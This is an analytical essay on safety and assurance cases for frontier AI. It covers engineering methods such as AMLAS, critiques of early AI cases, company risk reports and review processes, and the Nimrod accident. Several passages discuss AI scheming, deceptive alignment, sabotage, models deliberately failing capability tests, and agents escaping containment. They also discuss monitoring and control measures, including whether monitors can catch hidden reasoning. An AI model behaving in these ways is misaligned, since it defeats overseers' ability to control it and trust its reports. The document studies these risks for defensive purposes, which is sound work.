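Barrett and colleagues still found the exercise worthwhile, because looking for the numbers exposed weaknesses in the case. They suggest that developers choose which defeaters to investigate based on how much each could lower confidence in the top claim, whether it could break the logic, how likely it is to be true, and how much work it would take to resolve. For example, a doubt about whether the list of attackers is complete should normally come before a doubt about the marking of one test out of fifty, even if the marking is quicker to check.

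They recommend that developers use techniques like those of Assurance 2.0 as the possible harm grows, that somebody write common guidelines for assessing confidence, and that outsiders try to find faults in the case. They prefer diagrams to text for executives, who may have little technical background. That seems sensible if a diagram shows where the doubts are, rather than hiding them behind a single green light for the whole case.

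### York's route from one component to its social setting

In 2021, safety engineers at the University of York published AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method for building the part of a safety case that concerns a machine learning component inside an ordinary machine, such as a car. Each of its six stages produces evidence and a section of the argument. The table shows the stages applied to software that detects pedestrians for a self-driving car.

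| Stage | What the engineers have to establish |
|---|---|
| Scoping | Which of the car's hazards the detector could contribute to |
| Safety requirements | How far away it must detect a pedestrian, and in what light and weather |
| Data | Whether the images cover those conditions, including people who are partly hidden |
| Learning | Why the developers chose this kind of model, and whether it meets the requirements in their own tests |
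| Verification | Whether it also meets them on data that the developers did not have |
| Deployment | Whether it still works with the car's own cameras and computer, and what happens when conditions go beyond those tested |

The order matters because the requirements come from the car's hazards. Engineers learn little from an average accuracy of 99% if most of the errors involve people crossing at night. AMLAS also connects each piece of evidence to a decision made during development, so engineers cannot easily leave writing the safety case until the end.

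AMLAS covers only the machine-learning component of a system. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) puts the argument for that component inside a larger case. BIG stands for "balanced, integrated and grounded". A balanced case deals with safety alongside other ethical questions, such as privacy and fairness. An integrated case connects those questions to the technical evidence, so that a reader can trace one to the other. A grounded case follows established engineering practice, which includes considering the setting where the system is used and doing more work where the risk is greater.

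At the level of the whole system, engineers argue that the system is safe in its surroundings, even in conditions they did not design for. At the level above, developers argue that using the system is ethically acceptable, which includes showing who benefits and who bears the remaining risk. Evidence about the learned component supports both arguments but is not enough to establish either.

In the hospital example, AMLAS would apply to the model that writes summaries. The system-level argument would include the guard, the medical records and the doctors. Developing the ethical argument might reveal that the tool saves doctors time with every patient but omits more allergies when the notes are long, so people with chronic illnesses would bear most of the risk. Checking the tool against an overall limit of 1 in 1,000 would not reveal this.

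Habli and colleagues intend the BIG argument to cover general-purpose models as well as narrow ones, with particular attention to hazardous behaviour that emerges from advanced capabilities. The argument is more convincing for narrow systems. AMLAS works well when somebody can write a measurable requirement, and few people could write one for "helps with any office task". It also requires engineers to justify their training data, but a hospital that buys access to a language model cannot inspect the data behind it. The BIG argument does expose these gaps, and it gives the hospital a reason to demand information from its supplier.

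### What safety engineers think is missing

Habli also co-wrote, with Feakins and others, the most detailed criticism of frontier safety cases, so it comes from the same York tradition and does not independently confirm it. The paper begins with the reason Clymer and Buhl both give for borrowing the idea, which is the success of safety cases in dangerous industries. That success is no reason to expect AI developers' own cases to work if they adopt the name without the methods.

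Of the missing methods, Feakins and colleagues are most concerned about assurance through the whole life of a system. Early AI cases mainly defend a decision to deploy a finished model. An aircraft engine is safe to use because of the decisions engineers made as they designed it, and testing it by firing birds at it is only one of many later steps. In many frontier cases, the developer tests the finished model and argues that the results are not bad enough to stop the release. This argument leaves out earlier decisions, such as which data to remove before training or whether to build a model whose reasoning people cannot read.

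Hilton and others at the UK's AI Security Institute discuss development, but Feakins and colleagues criticise them for dividing it into parts such as a "pretraining safety case", because decisions at one stage affect the hazards at another. Feakins and colleagues also read the Institute's paper as implying that arguments about an organisation's culture matter only for less capable systems. They think the reverse may be true, because people who understand a powerful model poorly depend more on the organisation that runs it.

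Another complaint is that the cyber template cites evidence directly for its claim that the model poses no risk of novel cyberattacks, without explaining why the evidence is enough. Even if a test shows that a model did not invent a new kind of attack during the test, the developer still has to explain why that result supports a claim of "no risk".

Feakins and colleagues also find too little analysis of hazards. Some authors count only catastrophic harms, but a model with a badly specified goal might do minor damage in one setting and enormous damage in another. Engineers normally identify a hazard before they judge its severity, so that they do not leave out a fault because its early effects were small. Feakins and colleagues recommend a hazard log, a running record of each hazard and who is dealing with it.

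Their answer to extreme risks is less satisfactory. If severity were infinite, as it might seem for human extinction, even a negligible probability would give an infinite risk. They turn to the British rule that a company must reduce a risk until further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth, but no cost is disproportionate to an infinite harm. Someone would still have to state what chance of catastrophe is acceptable, because the rule does not specify one.

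Assurance specialists disagree about whether reviewers should read a "risk case", which argues that a system is dangerous, alongside the safety case. Clymer and colleagues briefly suggested this. Feakins and colleagues object that the risk case's inventors meant it to replace the safety case, and that Britain's Ministry of Defence considered and rejected it. Bloomfield and Rushby, however, recommend a countercase, which is much the same thing. We cannot judge from the idea's origin whether it helps reviewers find mistakes.

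### The critics' own case

Feakins and colleagues drew up an example in Goal Structuring Notation. Its top goal is that a frontier AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact. Below that are two hazardous events: the model has capabilities useful for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or it is deceptively aligned, meaning it behaves as its developers want during training while pursuing a different goal.

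For each event, the case sets separate goals for development, deployment and the period after release, and links each goal to evidence. Marks on some elements show where a separate statement of confidence belongs, which keeps the claim distinct from the strength of its support.

The reasoning about weapons shows how the parts connect:

1. The model can help with weapons because its pretraining data includes relevant science. Developers can filter the data but cannot remove everything, because there is too much of it.
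2. They use human feedback to train the model to refuse dangerous requests. This works imperfectly.
3. They add deliberative alignment, which trains the model to reason about written safety rules before it answers.
4. A named "risk owner" decides whether to accept what remains. This includes side effects, such as the tendency of human feedback to make models flatter their users.

Each step here responds to a weakness in the previous one, so the reader can see why each safeguard is there, which a simple list would not show. A particular person is accountable for the remaining risk.

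The evidence is less developed than the structure of the argument. It comes from published studies of techniques such as data filtering and automated auditing, so it can show that a technique has worked on some models. A developer would have to replace it with results for its own model. The top goal, as worded, also rules out catastrophe completely, which no such evidence could establish.

For scheming, in which a model secretly works against its developers, Feakins and colleagues cite research by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that studies deception by AI. Deliberative alignment reduced the measured behaviour from over 10% to under 1%. The model may really have changed, but it may instead have become better at recognising tests. The result is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, and the assurance case would need to list this second explanation as a defeater. The example is better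 organised than the work it criticises, but it is still a sketch, much like that work.

### Why the early cases were sketches

The early cases were not presented as complete. Anthropic described its 2024 examples as sketches of the argument's structure, and wrote that a full case could easily run to hundreds of pages, with detailed measurements and experimental designs. It hoped that such a case would set a limit on the probability of catastrophe. *Safety Cases*, by Hilton, Buhl and colleagues, also lists open research questions about how to write one.

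Some of those questions may not have an engineering answer yet. In *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, Long (2026) draws on his doctoral studies among York's safety researchers to argue that applying the first steps of a safety case to advanced AI immediately raises unsolved scientific problems. Engineers first draw a boundary around the system. If it is too narrow, they miss risks they are responsible for, and if it is too wide, they have to answer for things they cannot control. They then state the conditions in which the system will operate, usually concentrating on its intended use.

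Assurance cases are hard to write for AI systems. A language model may write software that strangers run years later, so it is unclear where the system ends. Criminals deliberately misuse models, so the analysis has to cover more than intended use. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents crossed the boundary their developers had drawn. *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) argues that nobody currently knows how to make a compelling case for a model capable enough to be dangerous.

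This is a good reply to the complaint that early cases lacked evidence or a full list of hazards. It does not excuse claims made without an argument, because an author can explain an inference in a sketch as well as in a finished document. It also does not excuse starting late, because a developer that cannot fully specify its model can still record, from the first day, which dangers it considered and why it chose one training method over another.

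### Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic has put much of its effort into risk reports, which estimate how dangerous a model is instead of arguing that it is safe. According to Feakins and colleagues, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research prefers this approach because he thinks safety cases make people reason worse. They reply that a proper safety case would collect evidence about risk throughout development anyway.

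In October 2025 Anthropic published a pilot report on sabotage risk. It assessed the risk that its models of that summer, chiefly Claude Opus 4, might act on their own in ways that later contributed to a catastrophe, for example by doing deliberately poor safety research or hiding flaws in code. Anthropic judged this risk to be "very low, but not completely negligible". It argued that Opus 4 probably had no consistent dangerous goals and lacked the skill to carry out complicated sabotage without getting caught.

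METR and a separate team inside Anthropic reviewed the report. Both accepted the estimate of risk but had doubts about some of the arguments and evidence, and Anthropic published their reviews. Readers can therefore see the scope, the reasoning, who checked it and what they disagreed with, a combination that few documents about frontier models provide.

The report also has two of the faults that Feakins and colleagues describe. It appeared about five months after Opus 4 went on sale, so it could not have informed the decision to release that model. And it gives no number for "very low", so readers might understand the term quite differently, as people did with the "fair chance" before the Bay of Pigs. METR also had to rely on Anthropic for much of its information.

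In a February 2026 revision of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic added regular risk reports and weakened its promise to pause when safeguards are inadequate. A risk report is less useful if the company does not say in advance what level of risk would make it pause, because readers of an honest report could learn that the danger had doubled and still not know whether the company had to act.

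### Google DeepMind's safety cases

Google DeepMind ties its safety cases to particular capabilities. Its Frontier Safety Framework defines critical capability levels, at which a model could cause severe harm without extra protection. When a model reaches one, the company writes a safety case to show that its safeguards have reduced the risk to an acceptable level. A corporate governance body must approve the case before the model becomes generally available. In September 2025 the company extended such reviews to some large internal deployments, which matters because a model can cause harm before customers use it.

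The safety case has a clear purpose in this procedure because the launch depends on the case being approved. It is less clear how rigorous the cases are. The reviewers work for the company, and the framework does not promise that outsiders will see the case. Outsiders can judge the policy but not the arguments made under it.

In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*, Phuong and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind explain how a developer could argue that a model is unable to do severe harm by scheming. They reason that a model could do such harm only if it could get around oversight and knew enough about its own situation to plan. They wrote five tests of the first ability and 11 of the second, and no model they tried reached a worrying level on either.

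This argument includes a reason why failing the tests should matter, which Feakins and colleagues found missing from the cyber template. If scheming requires both abilities, a model without them cannot do it. The main doubt is whether a model that fails lacks the abilities, since a model able to scheme might recognise the tests and fail them on purpose. The argument is therefore best suited to models that are clearly too weak to scheme, and is less useful as models approach the dangerous level.

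### OpenAI's proposal for training runs

On 28 September 2026, after repeated escapes by its agents, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which moves the safety case to an earlier stage. It proposes that developers should have to produce structured safety documents, ideally amounting to safety cases, before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI calls this ideal an "aspirational north star" and accepts that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

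The documents would cover how developers train the model to behave, how they contain it and how they monitor it. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* gives some of the details. Developers would look for training tasks that reward cheating, and penalise models that exploit them. They would track whether models recognise tests, and set thresholds that can block progress. Automated graders would not see a model's written reasoning, because the model might then learn to hide its intentions. Saved versions of the model would attack the test environment to find gaps, and developers would store records of agents' actions where nobody can edit them.

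The run would pause automatically if a serious alert received no response in time. This addresses OpenAI's slow response to its agents' attack in July. Nobody would have to persuade others to stop the run. But this depends on an alert, and a monitor built to catch known kinds of misbehaviour may miss a new one.

The rules for review are more exact than those for evidence. According to 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report on the guidelines, someone from another team must look for flaws in the safety case and write a dissent that includes a separate estimate of the risk. The training team must answer the dissent. A research leader, the head of safety and the chief scientist then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. Auditors would have enough access to check the claims. If someone finds a new problem that could invalidate the case, such as a security flaw, OpenAI would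 immediately start a plan to pause every affected run.

This is close to how defeaters work in Assurance 2.0. The written dissent also gives a critic more influence than a general invitation to speak up. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Zvi Mowshowitz calls the guidelines a good aspirational list and says that fully implementing them would put the company far ahead of current practice, but he does not think they would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. Because all three reviewers are senior managers, he would also give vetoes to the board and technical staff. He wants OpenAI to treat an attempted escape as an incident even when the safeguards stop it, which would make the scheme more like airlines' near-miss reporting.

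The guidelines covered reinforcement learning but not the deployment of models inside or outside the company, which was a significant gap. The July attack happened during an evaluation, so a rule about training alone might not have applied to it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, describes a wider system, with a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before it reaches customers. OpenAI now trains frontier models without live internet access. It also has teams of its strongest models try to reach the internet, break out, or contact agents they should not be able to contact.

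That last test checks the assumption that failed in July. It is good evidence about models no more capable than the attackers, but weaker evidence about a new model that is better at escaping. For scrutiny within the company, OpenAI writes that its Safety Advisory Group "may" review its decisions, which is a weaker check than the compulsory dissent and vetoes in the September guidelines.

OpenAI restarted frontier reinforcement learning on 1 October, three days after it published the guidelines. Singh reports in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* that METR and Redwood Research announced three weeks later that they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system. Under the guidelines, a vulnerability that undermines a safety case should lead to a pause. To judge whether these vulnerabilities undermined one, an outsider would have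 to see the safety case and find out which claims depended on the affected part of the system.

OpenAI had also dismissed Korbak, Wang and Balesni. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, the letter they wrote afterwards, says that Jasmine Wang had co-led the company's safety cases programme. Korbak was among the researchers who wrote the cyber template. Whatever the reasons for the dismissals, OpenAI lost experience that few people have, when it had just made safety cases more important.

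Outsiders may soon learn more. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations to assess its safeguards alongside its own safety cases. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, describes the plan for one of them, Apollo Research, which will have six people working inside OpenAI for four months. They will assess four claims:

- Training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' safeguards.
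- Strong tests and attacks do not provoke subversion.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- If a model reasoned about subversion, monitors could detect the reasoning.

Together these claims nearly form the outline of an assurance case. The claim about detection matters most, because two of the others depend on it. If a model can plan subversion without leaving a trace, a clean record in tests and daily use is much less reassuring. Apollo should therefore look for evidence for this claim that does not come from clean records, such as by training a model to subvert its safeguards and checking whether the monitors detect it.

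Apollo plans to publish its methods, its conclusions and the questions it could not assess. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but may not ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions. It cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors, but points out that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access Sam Altman promised in September.

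## Whether assurance cases improve safety or only document it

OpenAI and Google DeepMind now plan to use safety cases when they decide whether to train or release a model. This helps only if writing the case can change the decision, since a company could write one to justify a choice it has already made. The best-documented example of that failure is the safety case for the Nimrod, the British reconnaissance aircraft in which 14 people died over Afghanistan in 2006.

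### How the Nimrod's safety case went wrong

The aircraft caught fire after mid-air refuelling. Fuel had probably overflowed into a bay low in the fuselage and touched a hot-air pipe at about 400 degrees. The crew could not reach the bay, and it had no fire suppression system.

Regulations introduced in 2002 required a safety case for every military aircraft. For the Nimrod, the manufacturer, BAE Systems, did the first two phases, a Ministry of Defence project team did the third, and the technology company QinetiQ acted as independent adviser. The work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to *Normalisation of Deviance* in the London Review of Books.

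Haddon-Cave's inquiry published its findings as *The Nimrod Review* (2009). On paper the process had a list of hazards, risk categories, handover meetings and an outside check. The review's executive summary, reprinted as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, describes what happened at each stage:

- BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". The fire hazard from the hot pipe was both. The company then gave the impression that it had finished the job.
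- The project team put a fairly junior person in charge and did not read BAE's reports carefully. It later classified the fire hazard as "Tolerable".
- QinetiQ approved the work without having read any of the reports.

Haddon-Cave adds that the sign-off took place during a PowerPoint session. The people who flew and maintained the aircraft did not help write the case, and very few of them knew it existed. Army Technology reported that the project team's leader later said the explosion had been graded "improbable", and that a higher grade would have led to further action.

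Haddon-Cave found a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. NASA had reasoned similarly about the shuttle's O-rings. The Nimrod's record was especially weak evidence because the aircraft had changed. Engineers extended its hot-air system in about 1979 and fitted permanent refuelling equipment in about 1989, so earlier flights revealed little about the danger of the two together. In November 2004, a hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod. The safety case was still four months from completion, but nobody heeded the warning.

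The Ministry was also trying to cut costs by 20% in five years. *XV230 Chapter 13*, from the same review, lists work that nobody did in this period, such as monitoring trends in fuel leaks.

In this way, a weak culture can produce a case that looks rigorous. Each organisation assumed another had done the thinking, and each signature made the next one easier to give. Someone who counted the hazards, meetings and signatures would have seen a thorough process. They would have had to read the reports to find that the most dangerous hazard had not been addressed.

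Haddon-Cave still calls safety cases "invaluable", and he concluded that a careful one would have prevented the accident. That seems plausible, since fuel beside a very hot pipe is the kind of hazard a competent analysis should find. But he was judging after the fire, when he already knew which hazard mattered.

Many of his criticisms were also old, and paper safety was not limited to the air force. Lord Cullen, whose report on Piper Alpha led to compulsory safety cases offshore, later ran the inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash. Witnesses told him that outside consultants were writing railway operators' safety cases and that auditors tended to "chase paper trails" instead of checking what happened on the ground.

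### Whether arguing for safety biases the people who do it

Leveson (2011), in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, objects to the task of showing that a system is safe, because people who set out to do so are prone to confirmation bias. They notice evidence that supports their conclusion and explain away the rest. The designers already believe in their design, so a safety engineer who also argues for it adds little. She wants safety engineers to look for ways the system could be unsafe.

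In the MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry*, Leveson warns of a "Paperwork Culture" and gives the Nimrod as an example. Employees in such a culture spend their time writing elaborate arguments that a system is safe and little time making it safe.

Confirmation bias might also affect the regulator, who starts from the developer's argument and may adopt the developer's way of thinking. In a 2014 mailing-list thread, *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, Peter Ladkin asked why, if the bias was such a problem, the engineers who approve civil aircraft designs on the regulator's behalf did not suffer badly from it. Another engineer replied that the bias is common in every kind of regulation. The first 737 MAX crash, four years later, suggests that the approving engineers may have suffered from it, since Boeing employees to whom the regulator had delegated much of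 the work had accepted a poor assumption about pilots. Boeing was certifying the aircraft under prescriptive rules, not a safety case regime, so the example supports the second engineer's view.

A psychology experiment suggests that instructions can affect how fairly people judge evidence. Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) gave mixed evidence about the death penalty to students with strong views on it. Asking them to be fair and unbiased did not help much, but asking whether they would have judged each study the same way if its results had pointed in the other direction did reduce their bias. This gives some support to Leveson's alternative, though the students were in a very different situation from engineers with a launch date.

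Defenders of assurance cases have several remedies, and the Nimrod is a useful test of them.

Recording doubts as defeaters would have helped only in part. The Nimrod safety case had in effect recorded a doubt, because it listed the fire hazard as "Open". Under Assurance 2.0, nobody could have called the case complete while that doubt was open. But the project team eventually closed it by calling the hazard tolerable, so the value of recording doubts depends on the reasons people must give for closing them.

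QinetiQ was independent of BAE, but its review of the safety case failed because it did not do the reading. A company can guard against this by asking reviewers what they found. It could also plant errors in the case. If the reviewers catch only six of ten planted errors, they have probably missed real errors that are similarly hard to find.

Bloomfield and Rushby's countercase, in which a separate team argues that the system is unsafe, comes closest to what Leveson wants. A countercase would have rewarded somebody for asking what happens when fuel reaches the hot pipe. With a similar aim, Haddon-Cave proposed renaming safety cases "risk cases" so that nobody would assume safety at the start. The British government accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations, but the new name was one of the four it rejected, according to UK MAA's *5 years on from Haddon-Cave* (2014).

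The safety case for an aircraft that had entered service in 1969 could not begin at the design stage. A later British military manual, *MASSC Issue 3*, warns that people who start late tend to write an "apologetic" safety case. They use whatever evidence they already have without asking what evidence the claim needs. Developers of frontier models can still avoid this, though many early AI cases were written to defend models that were already finished.

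With these remedies, a good assurance case includes the search for danger that Leveson asks for. Her objection still applies to an organisation that adopts the argument without doing the search. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2020), in *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?*, reject the common complaint that engineers write safety cases only at the end of development, but they consider confirmation bias a credible risk.

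### Greenblatt's objections about AI

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research thinks that trying to write a safety case would have "bad epistemic effects" on AI researchers, because it puts them in the position of arguing that a model is safe. In *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases*, he proposes that companies publish risk reports instead.

*Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases* predicts that an emphasis on safety cases would mostly lead companies to write bad ones. Outsiders who pointed this out would not provoke much action, it argues, because "this safety case is poorly argued" is less alarming than "this model tried to sabotage our tests". But it also suggests that developers might include a safety case in the risk report so that others can criticise it. Its disagreement with defenders of safety cases is therefore partly about which document should come first.

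Joshua Clymer, who led one of the first frameworks for AI safety cases, thinks they are valuable mostly because they make researchers think more clearly. According to *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases*, Clymer said that working on them had led him to consider a failure too rare to show up in tests, in which one copy of a model might turn hostile and then persuade the other copies. A researcher's account of their own thinking is weak evidence, but Clymer's includes a specific example of something he learned. He agrees with Greenblatt that risk reports are the better near-term aim for policy, partly because safety cases take so much work.

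Greenblatt also doubts that companies could write a strong enough case in time. In *AI companies are unlikely to make high-assurance safety cases* (2025), he gives companies less than a 20% chance of making such a case for AI that outperforms top human experts, if they build it within four years. The case might have to show that the company's risk of causing an existential catastrophe over its whole lifetime is below 0.25%.

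One obstacle is security. The company would have to stop the most capable governments from stealing the model, even if they made the theft a top priority. Greenblatt thinks no company is likely to manage this in four years.

The other main obstacle is scheming. Even if all the evidence about a model turned out to be favourable, which he thinks is about 15% likely, he would still put the probability that it is scheming at around 3%. To lower that to 0.25%, the developer would need further evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 13.

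The hospital's test of 3,000 summaries had a likelihood ratio of 19, but it counted omissions by a tool that was not trying to hide them, whereas a scheming model might recognise that it was being tested. The developer could argue instead that its safeguards would stop a scheming model, but Greenblatt thinks there is a 40% chance that no affordable set of safeguards would justify claiming even a tenfold reduction in risk.

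Earlier AI systems might speed up safety research. Greenblatt estimates, optimistically, that they could add the equivalent of six years of work. About five of those years would come from systems powerful enough to need their own safety case, to show that they were not sabotaging the research.

These figures are one person's judgements, and other experts could reasonably differ. Clymer is more hopeful and thinks a couple of years of careful research could justify more than 90% confidence, perhaps 95%, that a superintelligent system is safe. But even 95% confidence leaves 5% doubt, 20 times Greenblatt's limit. Clymer also does not expect companies to offer high assurance against extinction-level threats for at least five years. The two mostly agree about high assurance but differ about how useful a weaker case would be.

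Greenblatt also predicted that no company would stop on its own if it could not make the case. He thinks the more responsible companies probably shouldn't, since they could use their models to reduce the risk from other companies' models. Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to weaken its promise to pause fits his prediction. The pauses later that year show more willingness to stop than he saw in 2025, when few companies had publicly said that slowing down might ever be right. But those pauses lasted weeks, and he was writing about a delay of many years.

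If he is right, requiring a high-assurance case would either stop development or, more likely, lead companies to quietly lower the standards and produce a document anyway. A company could avoid this by publishing the case it can make, marking the gaps, and stating in advance which gaps would make it stop development.

### Evidence on whether safety cases work

There is very little evidence on whether assurance cases improve safety. Habli and colleagues work at the University of York, where much of the method originated, so they have every reason to report favourable findings. But they found almost no serious research on whether the money and effort spent on a safety case would do more good elsewhere, and they warn of a "crisis of legitimacy".

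The main review that Habli and colleagues discuss is a 2017 report that David Rinehart, John Knight and Jonathan Rowanhill wrote for NASA. It surveyed more than 50 sources and interviewed nearly a dozen practitioners. It lists seven claimed benefits of assurance cases, including that they are more comprehensive than conventional methods and organise information better. Practitioners were often positive, but Habli and colleagues point out that the sources contained very little systematic empirical work, and a dozen people's views of their own methods cannot show that accidents became rarer.

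It is hard to tell from accident statistics whether safety cases work, even where a whole industry adopted them at once. British companies began drilling offshore in the mid-1960s, and safety cases became compulsory in 1993. Piper Alpha was the only platform disaster of its scale in those 28 years or so, and there has been none in the 33 years since. If such disasters happened at random and the rate stayed at one every 28 years, the chance of 33 years without one would be *e*<sup>−33/28</sup>, or about 31%. The record is therefore compatible with safety cases having made no difference. Operators also improved their equipment and emergency plans in the same years, so even a much longer record would not show which change was responsible.

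Leveson uses accident rates to argue the opposite, writing that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, have had much higher accident rates than others. *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* calls this a "bold statement". Her comparison has the same weakness as the favourable statistics, because offshore drilling was dangerous before anyone wrote a safety case for it, and governments tend to require safety cases where they are already worried about accidents.

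Habli and colleagues do not conclude that safety cases fail. Researchers have rarely measured the benefit of other safety activities either, so the useful comparison is with alternatives such as detailed prescriptive standards. They want researchers to study how a safety case is supposed to help, and to test rival explanations. One possible explanation is that engineers learn about their system by writing the argument themselves. If so, a company that saved time by having a language model write its safety cases would lose most of the benefit.

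Testing whether safety cases improve reviewers' judgement would be easier, because it does not require waiting for accidents. Researchers could give two groups of reviewers the same flawed system and the same evidence, with a structured argument for only one group, and count the flaws each group finds. A third group could receive a countercase. Such a study could show whether Leveson and Greenblatt are right about how people think when they read a safety case, though it would not settle whether safety cases prevent disasters. Habli and colleagues list several obstacles to such research, including a lack of funding and how few safety cases companies make public.

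### Making culture a claim inside the case

The Nimrod's safety case depended on an unwritten assumption that the people who signed it had done the work. An author can state such assumptions as claims about the organisation, with evidence for each.

In a worked example, the military manual divides the claim that aircrew are competent into three parts: they are qualified, they have flown recently enough, and someone regularly assesses them. Logbooks are evidence of recent flying only if pilots keep them up to date, so the case also needs evidence that supervisors check the logbooks every month. The manual uses this example to show that evidence includes what people do as well as the documents they can produce.

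An AI company could treat the claim "staff can stop a training run" in the same way. The table is an invented example of how it might divide the claim.

| Part of the claim | Evidence that is easy to produce | How it could mislead | Evidence that is harder to fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff on duty are able to stop the run | Written instructions | Nobody has tried them on a full-size run | An unannounced drill in which the run really stops |
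| They would notice a reason to stop it | Training records | Staff clicked through the course | Outsiders plant a warning sign and record who reacts |
| They do not need permission | A policy signed by the chief executive | Managers expect a telephone call first | Messages and timings from past stops |
| They will not suffer for it | A rule against retaliation | Managers delay a promotion instead | Pay and promotion records, checked by an outsider |
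| The run stays stopped until someone independent has looked | A completed review form | The reviewer approves every restart | The share of restarts that reviewers delayed or refused |

Likelihood ratios show why easily produced evidence is weak. Suppose that 99% of companies where staff really can stop a run have a written policy saying so, and that 90% of companies where they can't have one too. The likelihood ratio is 1.1, so the policy is almost no evidence that staff can stop a run. Now suppose a company can show that a junior engineer once stopped an expensive run over a false alarm and was promoted on schedule. If half of the companies where staff can stop a run could show such a case, and only 5% of the others could, the ratio would be 10. These numbers are made up, but the difference between the two kinds of evidence is probably real.

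Even the better evidence has limits. If staff stop the run in all of 30 drills, the 3/*n* rule supports a claim that they would fail to do so no more than about 10% of the time, but only if they behave the same way in a real emergency. People can show a kind of evaluation awareness too, because staff who suspect a drill know that stopping will do the company little harm and may earn them praise. A record with no stops at all might mean that nothing went wrong or that everyone was afraid to stop a run.

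Public events can supply both evidence and defeaters. OpenAI halted a training run in September 2026, which shows that the company can stop one, but not that a junior employee could have done it. Its dismissal of three safety researchers the following month would be a defeater for the claim that staff will not suffer for speaking up. OpenAI would answer that it dismissed them for other reasons, and an assessor would need to see the evidence before resolving the doubt.

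A poor safety culture can weaken every safeguard at once, so an author who treats the claims about testing, monitoring and incident response as independent will overstate confidence in the whole case. A company is also a poor judge of its own honesty, so outsiders should collect the evidence about its culture even when its staff collect the rest.

Feakins and colleagues think such claims may matter more as models become more capable, and criticise Hilton and colleagues for implying the opposite, but neither group offers data.

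Both could be partly right, because as models become more capable, an argument based on careful staff and a sound process can become less sufficient but more necessary. If a model can do little harm, a developer might reasonably rest most of its case on that argument. It would not be enough for a very capable model, since careful people can still train a model whose goals they do not understand. But the technical arguments for such a model depend more heavily on people, who have to run the tests honestly, keep the model contained and notice quickly if it escapes, which OpenAI failed to do in July 2026.
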